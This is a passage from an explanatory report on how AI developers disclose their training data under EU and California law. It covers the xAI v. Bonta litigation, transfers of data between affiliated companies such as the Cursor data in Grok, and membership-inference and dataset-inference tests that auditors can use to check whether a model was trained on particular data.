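| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | none | none |

The count of missing summaries is preliminary. Some may exist on pages the AI Accountability Lab hasn't found, and some models may share another model's summary. In August, for example, OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not have to publish a separate summary if Sol was based on Luna, but leaned towards treating them as separate models.

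IBM was the only company with full marks for training data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a company can apparently be unusually open about its data and still not publish the form that the law requires. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney all scored zero for data acquisition in the same index, but all three now have summaries. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary that the lab could find, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek now have them too. The requirement has probably led companies that had volunteered almost no information to disclose at least some.

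The August review describes the gaps that recur:

- Summaries are hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues had earlier suggested that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site.
- It is often unclear which models a summary covers. Google published a single document for a family of models that it had trained differently, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often showed important differences.
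- Most providers name Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions they used, so an outsider can't look up which pages were in it.
- No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires a list. Some, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.
- The wording is often vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which does not tell a reader whether it did so for the model in question.

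The missing domain lists matter most for provenance. Without them, an auditor who finds one of A's messages in a model's output can't easily judge whether the developer might have scraped it from the open web. The AI Office could treat the omission as a plain failure to fill in the template, without checking any individual work.

### California's AB 2013

California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in 2024. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 that are publicly available to Californians, including free ones. A developer must post documentation on its website before it releases a system or a substantial update. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no exemption for small companies or for models with openly available weights. The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft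 operation and national defence.

The documentation must include a high-level summary covering 12 topics. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, and state the number and types of data points. They must disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also disclose how they cleaned the data, when they collected it and first used it, and whether they used synthetic data.

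The words "sources or owners" matter for A and B because a full answer in California could identify A. The EU template lets a provider describe a private dataset without naming its supplier, unless the dataset is already publicly known. But California has no official template, and its law doesn't define how specific a high-level summary has to be. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. If B did the same, it could describe A's messages as partnership data without mentioning A.

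The law has no penalties of its own. A state assembly committee said it would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Department of Justice requested money to monitor compliance.

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. The company published a limited disclosure the next day. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law while the case continued.

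xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three arguments. The first concerns trade secrets. Developers spend heavily to find good data that their competitors aren't using, so a public account of that data would give rivals a roadmap. In xAI's view, forcing a company to reveal it without compensation amounts to taking its property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and does little for consumers, who care more about how a model performs. Finally, it calls the law unconstitutionally vague, because developers can't tell which datasets it covers or how much detail they owe.

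The trade-secret argument would suit a company like B, because competitors cannot get a sister company's private messages and B could plausibly claim that their source is commercially valuable. If courts accepted this, the law might protect the secrecy of the transfers that are hardest for outsiders to discover by other means.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued mostly in generalities. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data. The judge also rejected the vagueness argument at this stage, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint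 without apparent difficulty.

xAI's free-speech argument came closest to succeeding. US courts apply strict scrutiny to many laws that compel speech, so the state must show a compelling interest and a law that closely fits it. They are more lenient about commercial speech, such as information that helps buyers choose a product. The judge thought the disclosures required by AB 2013 were probably commercial speech and applied the more lenient test. The judge did not believe that training data information would be useless to every consumer, but found too little evidence to decide whether the law demands more disclosure than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which was not enough for an injunction.

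xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The state replied in July. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes its description of the disclosures as "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models. California also argued that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI answered in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

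Outside groups have supported the state. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against AI-assisted chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so if the data is secret. Even a high-level summary might not show whether the developer had removed the material, unless it described the filtering in some detail.

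The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The disclosure duty remains in force while the appeal is pending. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, so xAI could lose it and still win the case later with more specific evidence about its datasets. In *xAI v. Bonta*, Simpson (2026) thinks the case could set a precedent that weakens transparency laws across the United States.

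### Records that developers keep but do not publish

A law can also require developers to keep records for officials to inspect, without publishing them. China's 2025 standard on pre-training data takes this approach. B might then have to keep the agreement under which it received the messages, with A's name and the delivery date. Those records would be much better evidence of how the messages reached B than a public summary, and B would have less reason to object that competitors might read them. But the people who wrote the messages would learn nothing unless an official inspected the file and told them. The EU partly combines the two approaches, because the AI Office can demand the documents behind a published summary.

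## How rules and published summaries treat data from sister companies

The EU template sorts training data partly by who supplied it. It has one section for data from the provider's own users and another for private data from third parties, but none for data from affiliates. Because the provider is a single legal entity, a corporate group may report the same file in different sections depending on which of its companies puts the model on the market.

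### Where company A's file would go

Section 2.4 of the template covers user data from "all services and products of the provider", including mail services and social media platforms. The provider states whether it trained on people's interactions with the AI model and whether it used data from its other services, and if so, which ones. If A and B were one company, the million private messages would clearly belong in this section. The company would have to mention its social network, but would not have to say that the data consisted of private messages.

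B doesn't run the network, though, so on a literal reading A is a third party. The file then belongs in section 2.2.2, which covers private datasets that third parties supplied without a commercial licence from the rightsholders. Since it isn't publicly known, the European Commission asks B only for the file's modality, its languages and the nature of its content. "Text containing personal data, mostly in English" might be enough. Readers would then learn the kind of data but not the service it came from, whereas an entry in section 2.4 would reveal only the service.

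The exception covers only publicly known datasets, so a secret transfer can stay secret. If a newspaper reported that A had given B the messages, B would arguably have to name the file in its next update. The template doesn't define how widely known a dataset has to be for the exception to apply.

Section 2.2.1 covers data licensed commercially from rightsholders or their representatives. B might prefer to report the messages there, where it would only tick "Yes" and "Text". But the people who wrote the messages generally hold any copyright in them, so A would need terms of use that let it license the messages on their behalf.

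Section 2.3 covers data that the provider crawled or otherwise compiled from online sources. A crawler can't normally reach private messages, but it could collect public posts from A's network.

| Arrangement | Section | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are one company | 2.4 | The company trained on text from users of its social network |
| B trains the model, but A markets it as its own | 2.4 | The same |
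| B markets the model, and A delivers the file | 2.2.2 | B obtained private text containing personal data from someone |
| B markets the model under a valid licence from A | 2.2.1 | B has a licence for some text |
| B's crawler copies public posts from A's site | 2.3 | A's domain name, if it is among the largest |

The second row is possible because the AI Act also treats a company as the provider if it has someone else develop a model and markets that model under its own name. The common owner could therefore change what the public learns by choosing which company markets the model.

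### When one company passes a model to another

A firm that modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added, and only if the change is large enough to make it the provider. The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, so a company that does a little fine-tuning may not have to publish a summary.

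The rule applies only if the original model was already on the EU market. Suppose A trained a model on the messages and sold it in the EU, and B then trained it further on a large collection of code. B's summary would list the code, name A's model and link to A's summary. An auditor could follow that link and see user data from a social network listed in section 2.4.

If A had never put its model on the market, the limit wouldn't apply as worded, and B's summary should cover all the training, including A's. But the "model dependencies" field also covers only models already on the EU market, so if B wrongly reported just its own code, readers wouldn't learn about A's earlier model from that field.

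A provider that fine-tunes its own model can publish a summary of only the new data and link to the original summary. The developer of Grok instead revised its existing document, so readers can compare the two versions.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The first version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), is dated 8 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the model's launch that day and said it wasn't yet available in the EU, where xAI released it on 14 July. The second version, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), came out on 12 August. It has the same title but also covers Grok 4.6.

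| Field | 8 July | 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | xAI LLC | SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC" |
| Model | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, fine-tuned from Grok 4.5 |
| Social media text | "social media posts" | "X social media posts" |
| Data from Cursor, a coding tool | No mention | "anonymized Cursor workflow data", in the added training for Grok 4.6 |
| Private third-party datasets | Yes, without names | Yes, without names, but with examples such as licensed visual content |
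| Largest crawled domains | Types of site | Types of site, with X as the one named example |
| Provider's other services | Yes, but describes only Grok | Yes, but describes only Grok |

The August version made the source of the social media posts explicit. The July version's only reference to X was a statement that xAI doesn't train on data from X users who have opted out. But the European addendum to xAI's privacy policy, in effect since April 2025, already listed adults' public X posts as training data, separately from other publicly available data (xAI, 2025). An auditor who relied on the July summary alone could have missed a source that the company had disclosed more than a year earlier.

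It is still unclear how the posts reached Grok. SpaceXAI lists X among the crawled domains, but X and Grok belong to the same division of SpaceX, so the posts could have come through an internal feed. Neither version identifies the company that runs X. If the provider runs it, the posts look more like user data from one of its "other services", which SpaceXAI describes only in terms of Grok.

Even the provider's name is uncertain. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) still named the provider as xAI LLC on 29 July, so the August summary implies that the name changed within two weeks. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes SpaceXAI as a trading name of XAI LLC. A company register could probably settle this, and a regulator or claimant would want to check it before sending a formal demand.

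The larger omission is Cursor's data. *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor's post for the model's launch, says that training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" on how people and AI agents work with code. "Trillions" suggests at least two trillion tokens, more than 60,000 times as many as in A's file. If a provider can leave a source that large unnamed, the absence of A's name from B's summary would be very weak evidence that B did not use A's data.

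Cursor's post shows that its data was used in training before Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's August summary mentions Cursor data only in the added training, so a reader would probably conclude that the data first went into Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI also answered "Not applicable" where the template asks for publicly known private datasets, although Cursor had described its data publicly five weeks earlier. SpaceXAI could reply that the dataset has no public name, or that it counted the data as coming from "users and contractors", a phrase in its general description. SpaceXAI doesn't state whether the earlier Cursor data was also anonymised.

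Cursor also disclosed that a snapshot of its own code was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unclear size on Cursor's coding test. Neither summary mentions this. Even an accurate list of the data a partner meant to supply can therefore differ from the data the developer trained on.

### When SpaceX acquired Cursor

SpaceX's acquisition of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, took effect on 14 August 2026, two days after the second summary. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) cites SpaceX's regulatory filing for the date, and *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (The Next Web) gives the same date.

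| Date in 2026 | Event | Cursor's tie to the Grok developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | SpaceX acquires xAI | None announced |
| April | SpaceX and Cursor announce a partnership, with an option to buy | Linked firm |
| 16 June | SpaceX and Cursor announce a merger agreement | Linked firm |
| 8 July | xAI publishes the Grok 4.5 summary | Linked firm |
| 12 August | SpaceXAI publishes the Grok 4.6 update | Linked firm |
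| 14 August | The merger takes effect | Affiliate |

Fortune (2026) described the April deal as a $10 billion collaboration that gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. According to Nordqvist, SpaceX provided computing capacity, while Cursor contributed staff, datasets, prompts and code. In June, SpaceX said it had been training a model jointly with Cursor "for the past few months" (The National, 2026).

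The data therefore moved before the companies had a common owner. According to SpaceXAI's model card, the latest data in Grok 4.6's supplemental training is from June 2026. If Cursor's terms at that time let it share users' data only with affiliates, they would not have covered this transfer. An auditor would need the terms from the first half of 2026, since later ones might describe SpaceX as the parent company.

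The same kind of data could now move to a different section of the template. Cursor's maker and SpaceXAI are sister companies, much like A and B, and SpaceXAI might start to report Cursor as one of its own services. An auditor comparing successive summaries might mistake the moved data for a new source.

Data can also come from a parent company. *'It will inherit your thoughts'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told SpaceX employees they would be Grok's "parents" as it trains on company data. SpaceXAI could treat SpaceX as a third party and report this data in section 2.2.2, or report it under "other sources" in section 2.6.

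### How Meta, OpenAI and Google report their own services

Meta, OpenAI and Google all name an Irish company as the provider. In Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark, the provider is Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. Meta gives the release date as "4/8/26" and the last update as "7/8/26". *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), gives these dates as 8 April and 8 July. Many European readers would take them for dates in August, but they can't be, because the lab assessed the document on 21 July. The lab couldn't find the earlier version of the summary.

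Meta reports data from its own services in three places. It lists public Facebook and Instagram posts under publicly available datasets, although that section of the template is only for collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download. It lists "information from Meta's products and services" under private data from third parties, and "1st party services like Facebook and Instagram" under user data. These may be different datasets, in which case Meta hasn't broken the rule against reporting one dataset twice. The word "like" makes it unclear whether other services, such as WhatsApp, also supplied data. Even so, the lab gave the user data section 86 percent for transparency.

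Meta also has a general page about its training data, with twelve headings that closely match California's twelve topics. It confirms that Meta trains on people's interactions with its AI features but doesn't name any legal entity. Neither document shows whether one Meta company passed data to another.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists OpenAI Ireland Ltd. as the provider. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained on interactions with the AI model, and "Yes" when asked about interactions with its other services, giving ChatGPT and Codex as examples. People use both to interact with OpenAI's models. Perhaps OpenAI took the first question to mean conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and counted chats with earlier models under the second. Meta and xAI answered "Yes" to both. An auditor who compared only the answers to the first question would wrongly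 conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats.

OpenAI and xAI also describe their private third-party data in almost the same sentence, with mainly the names changed. Each writes that it "partnered with third parties to access data spanning a diverse set of domains". Readers can learn little about either company's data from wording this generic.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family and lists Google Ireland Limited as the provider. For user data, Google refers to its "products and services" and gives chats with Gemini Apps as the only example. It doesn't mention Gmail or YouTube there, but its wording doesn't exclude them. Under "other sources", it includes datasets that it acquires or generates in its business operations, which could describe almost anything a sister company supplied. The blogger Maynard compared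 several providers' summaries and found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources. Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 has no section on user data and doesn't indicate whether LinkedIn or GitHub supplied any.

Meta, OpenAI and Google all appear to treat the whole group's services as the provider's own. None separates the services that the Irish company runs from those its affiliates run. If B did the same, it would report A's messages in section 2.4 and have to mention a social network. A shared brand may make this approach feel natural, and B might not adopt it if A's network had a different name.

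### Records under data protection law

The GDPR should leave a better record of a transfer within a group. It places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Companies with a common owner are separate controllers if they make those decisions separately, so when A delivers the messages and B decides to train on them, one controller is disclosing data to another. Under the law's preamble, a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing data for internal administration, but training a commercial model is hard to describe as internal administration.

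Several documents should then exist:

- A's privacy notice, which has to give the recipients of the data or at least their categories (Article 13).
- B's own notice to the people in the file, which has to state where B got the data, normally within a month (Article 14). If contacting a million people would take disproportionate effort, B can rely on an exception, but it must still make the information public.
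- Internal records of processing at both companies, which regulators can demand (Article 30). A's must list at least the categories of recipients.
- An agreement on who does what, if A and B decided on the training together (Article 26), or a processing contract if B handled the messages only on A's instructions (Article 28).

xAI's European addendum shows how a notice can help. It names X.AI LLC as the controller, identifies public X posts as a source and gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training. It doesn't explain how the posts arrive.

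Under Article 15, someone who wrote one of the messages can also ask A who received it and ask B where it came from. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that people are generally entitled to the names of actual recipients, not just categories of recipient. An outsider with no investigative powers could therefore get direct evidence of the route if one user agreed to send both requests. Either company might give a false or incomplete answer, and B might reply that it can't identify the writer in its copy of the file. But if A names B and B denies having the data, a regulator has good reason to look further.

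Users' objections create another kind of record. *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, Datenschutz Hamburg, explains that Meta planned to train on European adults' public posts from 27 May 2025, relying on legitimate interests. Users could object under Article 21 without giving reasons and would receive confirmation. They had to object separately for Facebook and Instagram unless they had linked the accounts. An objection applies only to future training.

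If A's users could object in the same way, A would have to pass their objections on to B. An auditor could compare A's dated list of objections with the file that B received. Any message in the file from someone who had objected before A delivered it would point to a problem with permission, even if the rest of the file was lawful.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to very large platform companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Unlike the AI Act's rules for providers, it treats a corporate group as one undertaking, so a gatekeeper can't avoid it by moving a service to a sister company. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs users' consent to combine personal data from a core service, such as a social network, with data from its other services, or to use that data in services it provides separately. Gatekeepers have to report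 to the Commission on how they comply and publish a summary. If A belonged to a gatekeeper, an auditor could ask for evidence that the people who wrote the messages had consented to B using them.

Whether training counts as combining data is unsettled. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts. It took the preliminary view that mixing Facebook and Instagram data in a training set wasn't a prohibited combination, because Meta wasn't linking particular users' data across services. Other courts or the Commission could disagree. The law also doesn't cover some obvious cases. In October 2024, the Commission decided not to designate X's social network, so at that point these limits didn't apply to the transfer of its posts to Grok.

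### California's exclusion for affiliates

California's AB 2013 defines a developer as someone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. Affiliates don't count as members of the public. If A built a system that only B and other companies in the group could use, A wouldn't have to publish anything about the system's training data.

This exclusion depends on who uses the system, not on who supplied the data. If B offers a chatbot to Californians, it can't leave out A's messages just because A is an affiliate.

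A harder case arises if A trains a model on the messages for internal use, which requires no disclosure, and then passes it to B, which fine-tunes it and releases it to the public. B is then a developer, because the law counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance as a substantial modification. The law requires B to document the data that "the developer" used for training, and B could argue that A was the one that used the messages. But the law also requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's development, which seems to include the messages.

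## Testing a finished model for traces of particular data

Data cards and public summaries are the developer's own account of its training data. An auditor can check that account against the model using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item or dataset was in the model's training data. To test one of company A's messages, the auditor needs a copy of the message and access to company B's model, but no paperwork from either company.

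### Loss and the threshold test

Since training improves a model's predictions of the training text, a model should predict a message it was trained on slightly better than a similar one it wasn't. The usual measure is the loss, which averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities p that the model gave to the message's n tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Suppose a message has three tokens, and B's model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The loss is 1.46. If training on the message raised the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss would fall to 1.11. Anyone can calculate the loss for a model with open weights, but commercial chatbots often return only text, so an auditor may need B's help to get the probabilities.

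The simplest test counts an item as training data if the model's loss on it is below a set threshold. But some text is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. "Happy birthday, see you Saturday" has a low loss in almost any model, while a message full of unusual names may have a high loss even after training.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues tried the threshold test on an image classifier they had trained on half of a set of 50,000 images. The test was right about 60 percent of the time. But of the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which the test rates as most likely to be training data, only 48 percent had been used in training, no better than chance.

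For this reason, they recommend judging a test by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of items used in training that the test correctly reports, and the false positive rate is the share of unused items that it wrongly reports. If the result may support an accusation, the false positive rate has to be low, and the test should be judged by how many used items it still finds at that rate.

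Many papers instead give the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen used item scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC can hide what matters to an auditor, because a test that identified one user in a thousand with certainty and guessed about everyone else would still have an AUC of about 0.5.

### The likelihood-ratio test

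In 2017, Shokri and co-authors introduced shadow models, which the tester trains on known data to learn how a model's outputs differ between items it was trained on and items it was not. The tester then trains another network to recognise that difference. When Carlini and colleagues re-tested the method on their image set, it identified only 0.3 percent of the training images at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

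Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), also trains such models, now usually called reference models, but judges each item by its own standard:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the item and half without it.
2. Record each model's confidence p in the item and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve.
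3. Fit one bell curve to the models trained with the item and another to those trained without it.
4. Measure the target model's confidence c on the same scale and divide the height of the first curve at c by the height of the second.

As a formula:

Λ = p(c | trained with the item) / p(c | trained without the item)

Suppose that for one message, the curve for models trained on it is centred on 2, the curve for models not trained on it is centred on 1, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. If B's model scores 2, the ratio is e², so this score is about 7.4 times as likely if B used the message as if it didn't. For a common birthday greeting, the two curves would nearly coincide, and the ratio would stay close to 1 whether or not B had used it.

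With 256 reference models, LiRA detected 8.4 percent of the images used in training at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. On a small language model, it detected 1.4 percent of the sentences used in training. A version that needs less computation trains only reference models without the item and checks whether the target model's confidence on the item is unusually high compared with theirs.

### How much a positive result is worth

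If an auditor applied a test with a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent to 10,000 messages, 1,000 of which B had used for training, the test would flag 50 of the used messages and 90 of the unused ones. Only 36 percent of the 140 flagged messages would have been in the training data. For a message the test didn't flag, the chance that B had used it would fall only from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

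The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the messages B used. It would be 83 percent if B used half of them and about 0.5 percent if B used one in a thousand. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can be added to existing tests to limit the expected share of wrong flags.

For A's file, the total number of flags may be more useful than any single flag. The test should flag about 10,000 of the million messages if B trained on none of them, and about 50,000 if B trained on all of them. This difference is only meaningful if the false positive rate is actually 1 percent. If the rate for this kind of message were 5 percent, the test would flag about 50,000 even if B had trained on none of them.

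### Experiments on language models

Large language models are harder to test than small image classifiers because they are usually trained on each document only once or a few times, among a huge number of others. In 2024, Duan and co-authors found that existing tests often barely beat random guessing on such models. Earlier papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8, but in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trace these scores to how those papers chose their examples. The papers had counted text from before the model's training cutoff as training data and text from after it as unused.

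Das, Zhang and Tramèr built classifiers that never query the model, and on several benchmarks these outperformed published tests for whether a text was in the model's training data. If a benchmark's "unused" articles mention events from 2023 and its "used" ones don't, a classifier can separate them by date alone. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that a test detects whether the model was trained on a text.

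Most of the tests that Duan and co-authors found weak did not use reference models, because training even one large model is expensive. To see whether stronger tests would do better, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 of them at a time. When they trained the target model typically, with one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by enough to settle a dispute over one document. Of the 1,000 samples it scored highest for one model, 287 had not been in the training data.

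The test was more accurate when a model had trained on the same data repeatedly. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.80 after ten passes. This matters for B because developers often go over a small fine-tuning set several times, so a file of messages would probably be easier to detect if it was used in fine-tuning than in pre-training.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on OLMo 2 1B, one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The researchers reconstructed the exact order of the model's training data, then re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of training before fine-tuning, with some of the original text replaced by new documents. They chose these documents at random, one from each of 7,814 pairs matched by type, length and difficulty. The institute's own run used the same data except for the replaced text,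 so it provided a nearly perfect reference model trained without the new documents.

They focused on 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never seen and that they inserted only once. An inserted document became about 2 percent more predictable per token, on average, than its partner. This difference was clear across thousands of pairs but too small to identify most individual documents. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6 percent of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1 percent. With the twin as the reference, the main test detected 3.8 percent, and a version that allowed for noise in each document detected 8.8 percent.

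Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the main test's rate to 16.5 percent. The test then found 52 percent of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Of the documents in the experiment, the short posts are probably the most similar to private messages. An outsider would not have the twin. The overall rate fell to 8.2 percent with a reference trained on the same data in a different order, and to 2.8 percent with the published checkpoint from before this stage.

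More copies greatly improved detection. The table gives the results for scientific papers at a 1 percent false positive rate. The last column is calculated from the rates in the table.

| Copies in the training data | Used papers that the test found | Share of flags that would be correct if one paper in ten was used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 2 | 14% | 61% |
| 4 | 41% | 82% |
| 8 | 79% | 90% |

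The figures for repeated papers are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. The experiment also covers only one fairly small model, so the rates may differ for a model like B's.

Traces fade as training continues. Documents inserted early in the run had lost at least 79 percent of their peak effect by the end. But fine-tuning the model into a chatbot afterwards removed only 11 percent of the average effect that remained, so B could not count on that step to hide the messages.

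Banaei and colleagues also found that papers they had never inserted became more predictable, because the model had trained on other papers like them. This side effect was larger than the additional effect of inserting a paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had similarly reported in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones. They pointed out that an accused company could discredit the auditor by demonstrating these errors to a judge. B could do this if it had trained on public posts from A's network, because that training would also make A's private messages more predictable.

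### Dataset inference

Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many items to test whether a developer trained on a whole collection. Maini and co-authors proposed it in 2021 and extended it to language models in 2024. The auditor needs a suspect set, such as A's file, and a comparison set of similar items that the developer certainly did not use. The auditor runs several membership tests on every item, learns which combination of scores best separates the two sets, and checks whether the remaining difference is too large to be due to chance.

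Pooling works because the average of n independent differences varies only 1/√n as much as a single one. In the OLMo experiment, the difference within a pair averaged 0.71 standard deviations. Over 13 pairs, that becomes 0.71 × √13, or about 2.6 standard errors. A false positive rate of 5 percent requires only 1.64, so 13 pairs were enough to detect training 80 percent of the time. With the older checkpoint as reference, the average difference was only 0.27 standard deviations, and the test needed 87 pairs.

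A's file of a million messages is large enough for the test, but the comparison set is a problem. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers with Stack Exchange posts, neither of which were in the model's training data, the test wrongly reported the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Adding more papers would not have helped, because the two kinds of text differ systematically.

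### Distributional fingerprints

Some newer methods look for a dataset's general character rather than testing individual items. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* describes a method for data owners who can see only a model's text output and suspect the developer of disguising their data. Its main example is a set of patient-doctor conversations from the website HealthCareMagic. When the developer paraphrased the conversations before fine-tuning, an ordinary membership test rated a decoy set of ChatGPT-generated conversations as more likely than the real set to be the training data.

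The fingerprint method first prompts the model with neutral text and collects its answers. It then varies those answers to make new prompts, so that the owner's data doesn't influence what the model writes. Next, it compares the collected text with the owner's dataset in both meaning and vocabulary. Each word gets a relevance score:

r(w) = √f(w) × log(f(w) / g(w))

Here f is the word's frequency in the dataset and g is its frequency in general language. Words such as "query" and "ChatDoctor" scored highly in the HealthCareMagic data and were still prominent in the model's answers after paraphrasing.

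A similarity above a set threshold counts as evidence of use. In direct comparisons between datasets, a different part of the HealthCareMagic data scored 0.99 against the original, and a paraphrased version scored 0.97. The ChatGPT decoy scored 0.587, just below the threshold of 0.6 for those comparisons, which suggests that an independent dataset on the same subject could sometimes exceed it.

A more basic difficulty with A's file is that people on A's network probably use much the same slang in public posts as in private messages. If B had scraped only the public posts, its model might still show A's fingerprint, so the method could point to A's network as a source without showing that B had the file.

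*idSCD* (2026) describes another dataset fingerprint, which requires access to the model's internals. It was tested on 27 combinations of training data for classifying emotions, writers' native languages and medical texts. The paper warns against treating its results as definitive proof, especially in legal settings.

### The argument that such tests cannot prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that the problem goes deeper than weak tests. Their argument has four premises:

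1. To prove that B trained on a message, an accuser must show that the test result would have been unlikely if B hadn't. In other words, the test needs a low false positive rate.
2. That rate is the probability that the test would flag a model trained in the same way as B's, on the same data without the message.
3. An outsider can't produce such models, because the rest of B's data and its training procedure are secret and retraining a large model is too expensive.
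4. No substitute for those models gives a reliable estimate of the rate.

They conclude that an outsider can't put a limit on the false positive rate, so B can always plausibly deny the accusation.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. The first substitute is text too new to be in the training data, but this fails because, as Das, Zhang and Tramèr pointed out, old and new text differ in other ways. An accuser could reduce this difference by using only text from just before and just after the training cutoff. But developers don't always state the cutoff accurately, and they may have collected a particular source years earlier. The method also can't be used for older text.

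Maini and co-authors suggested unpublished drafts of the same work as another substitute. Drafts are usually less polished than the final version, so they might be harder for a model to predict even if it never trained on the final version. Publication can also make the final version easier to predict, because other texts then discuss it. Suppose J. K. Rowling could just as easily have named Harry Potter "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the published book more easily than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has articles about Harry Potter. A test could therefore falsely indicate that the model was trained on the book.

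Even a perfectly matched comparison set can give the wrong false positive rate for a particular message. For example, half of all models trained without that message might still predict it very well, while none would predict any other message that well without training on it. The true false positive rate for the message would be 50 percent, but testing the other messages would suggest that it is zero.

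Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of membership test, in which someone picks the text at random from a set of equally likely alternatives before training. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article, chosen from a billion possibilities. Because the choice is random, a model that wasn't trained on the article has at most a 1 percent chance of ranking the real number among its top 10 million, whatever else it was trained on. Tests that use canaries, which are random texts planted in data for this purpose, rely on the same reasoning.

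### Replies to the argument

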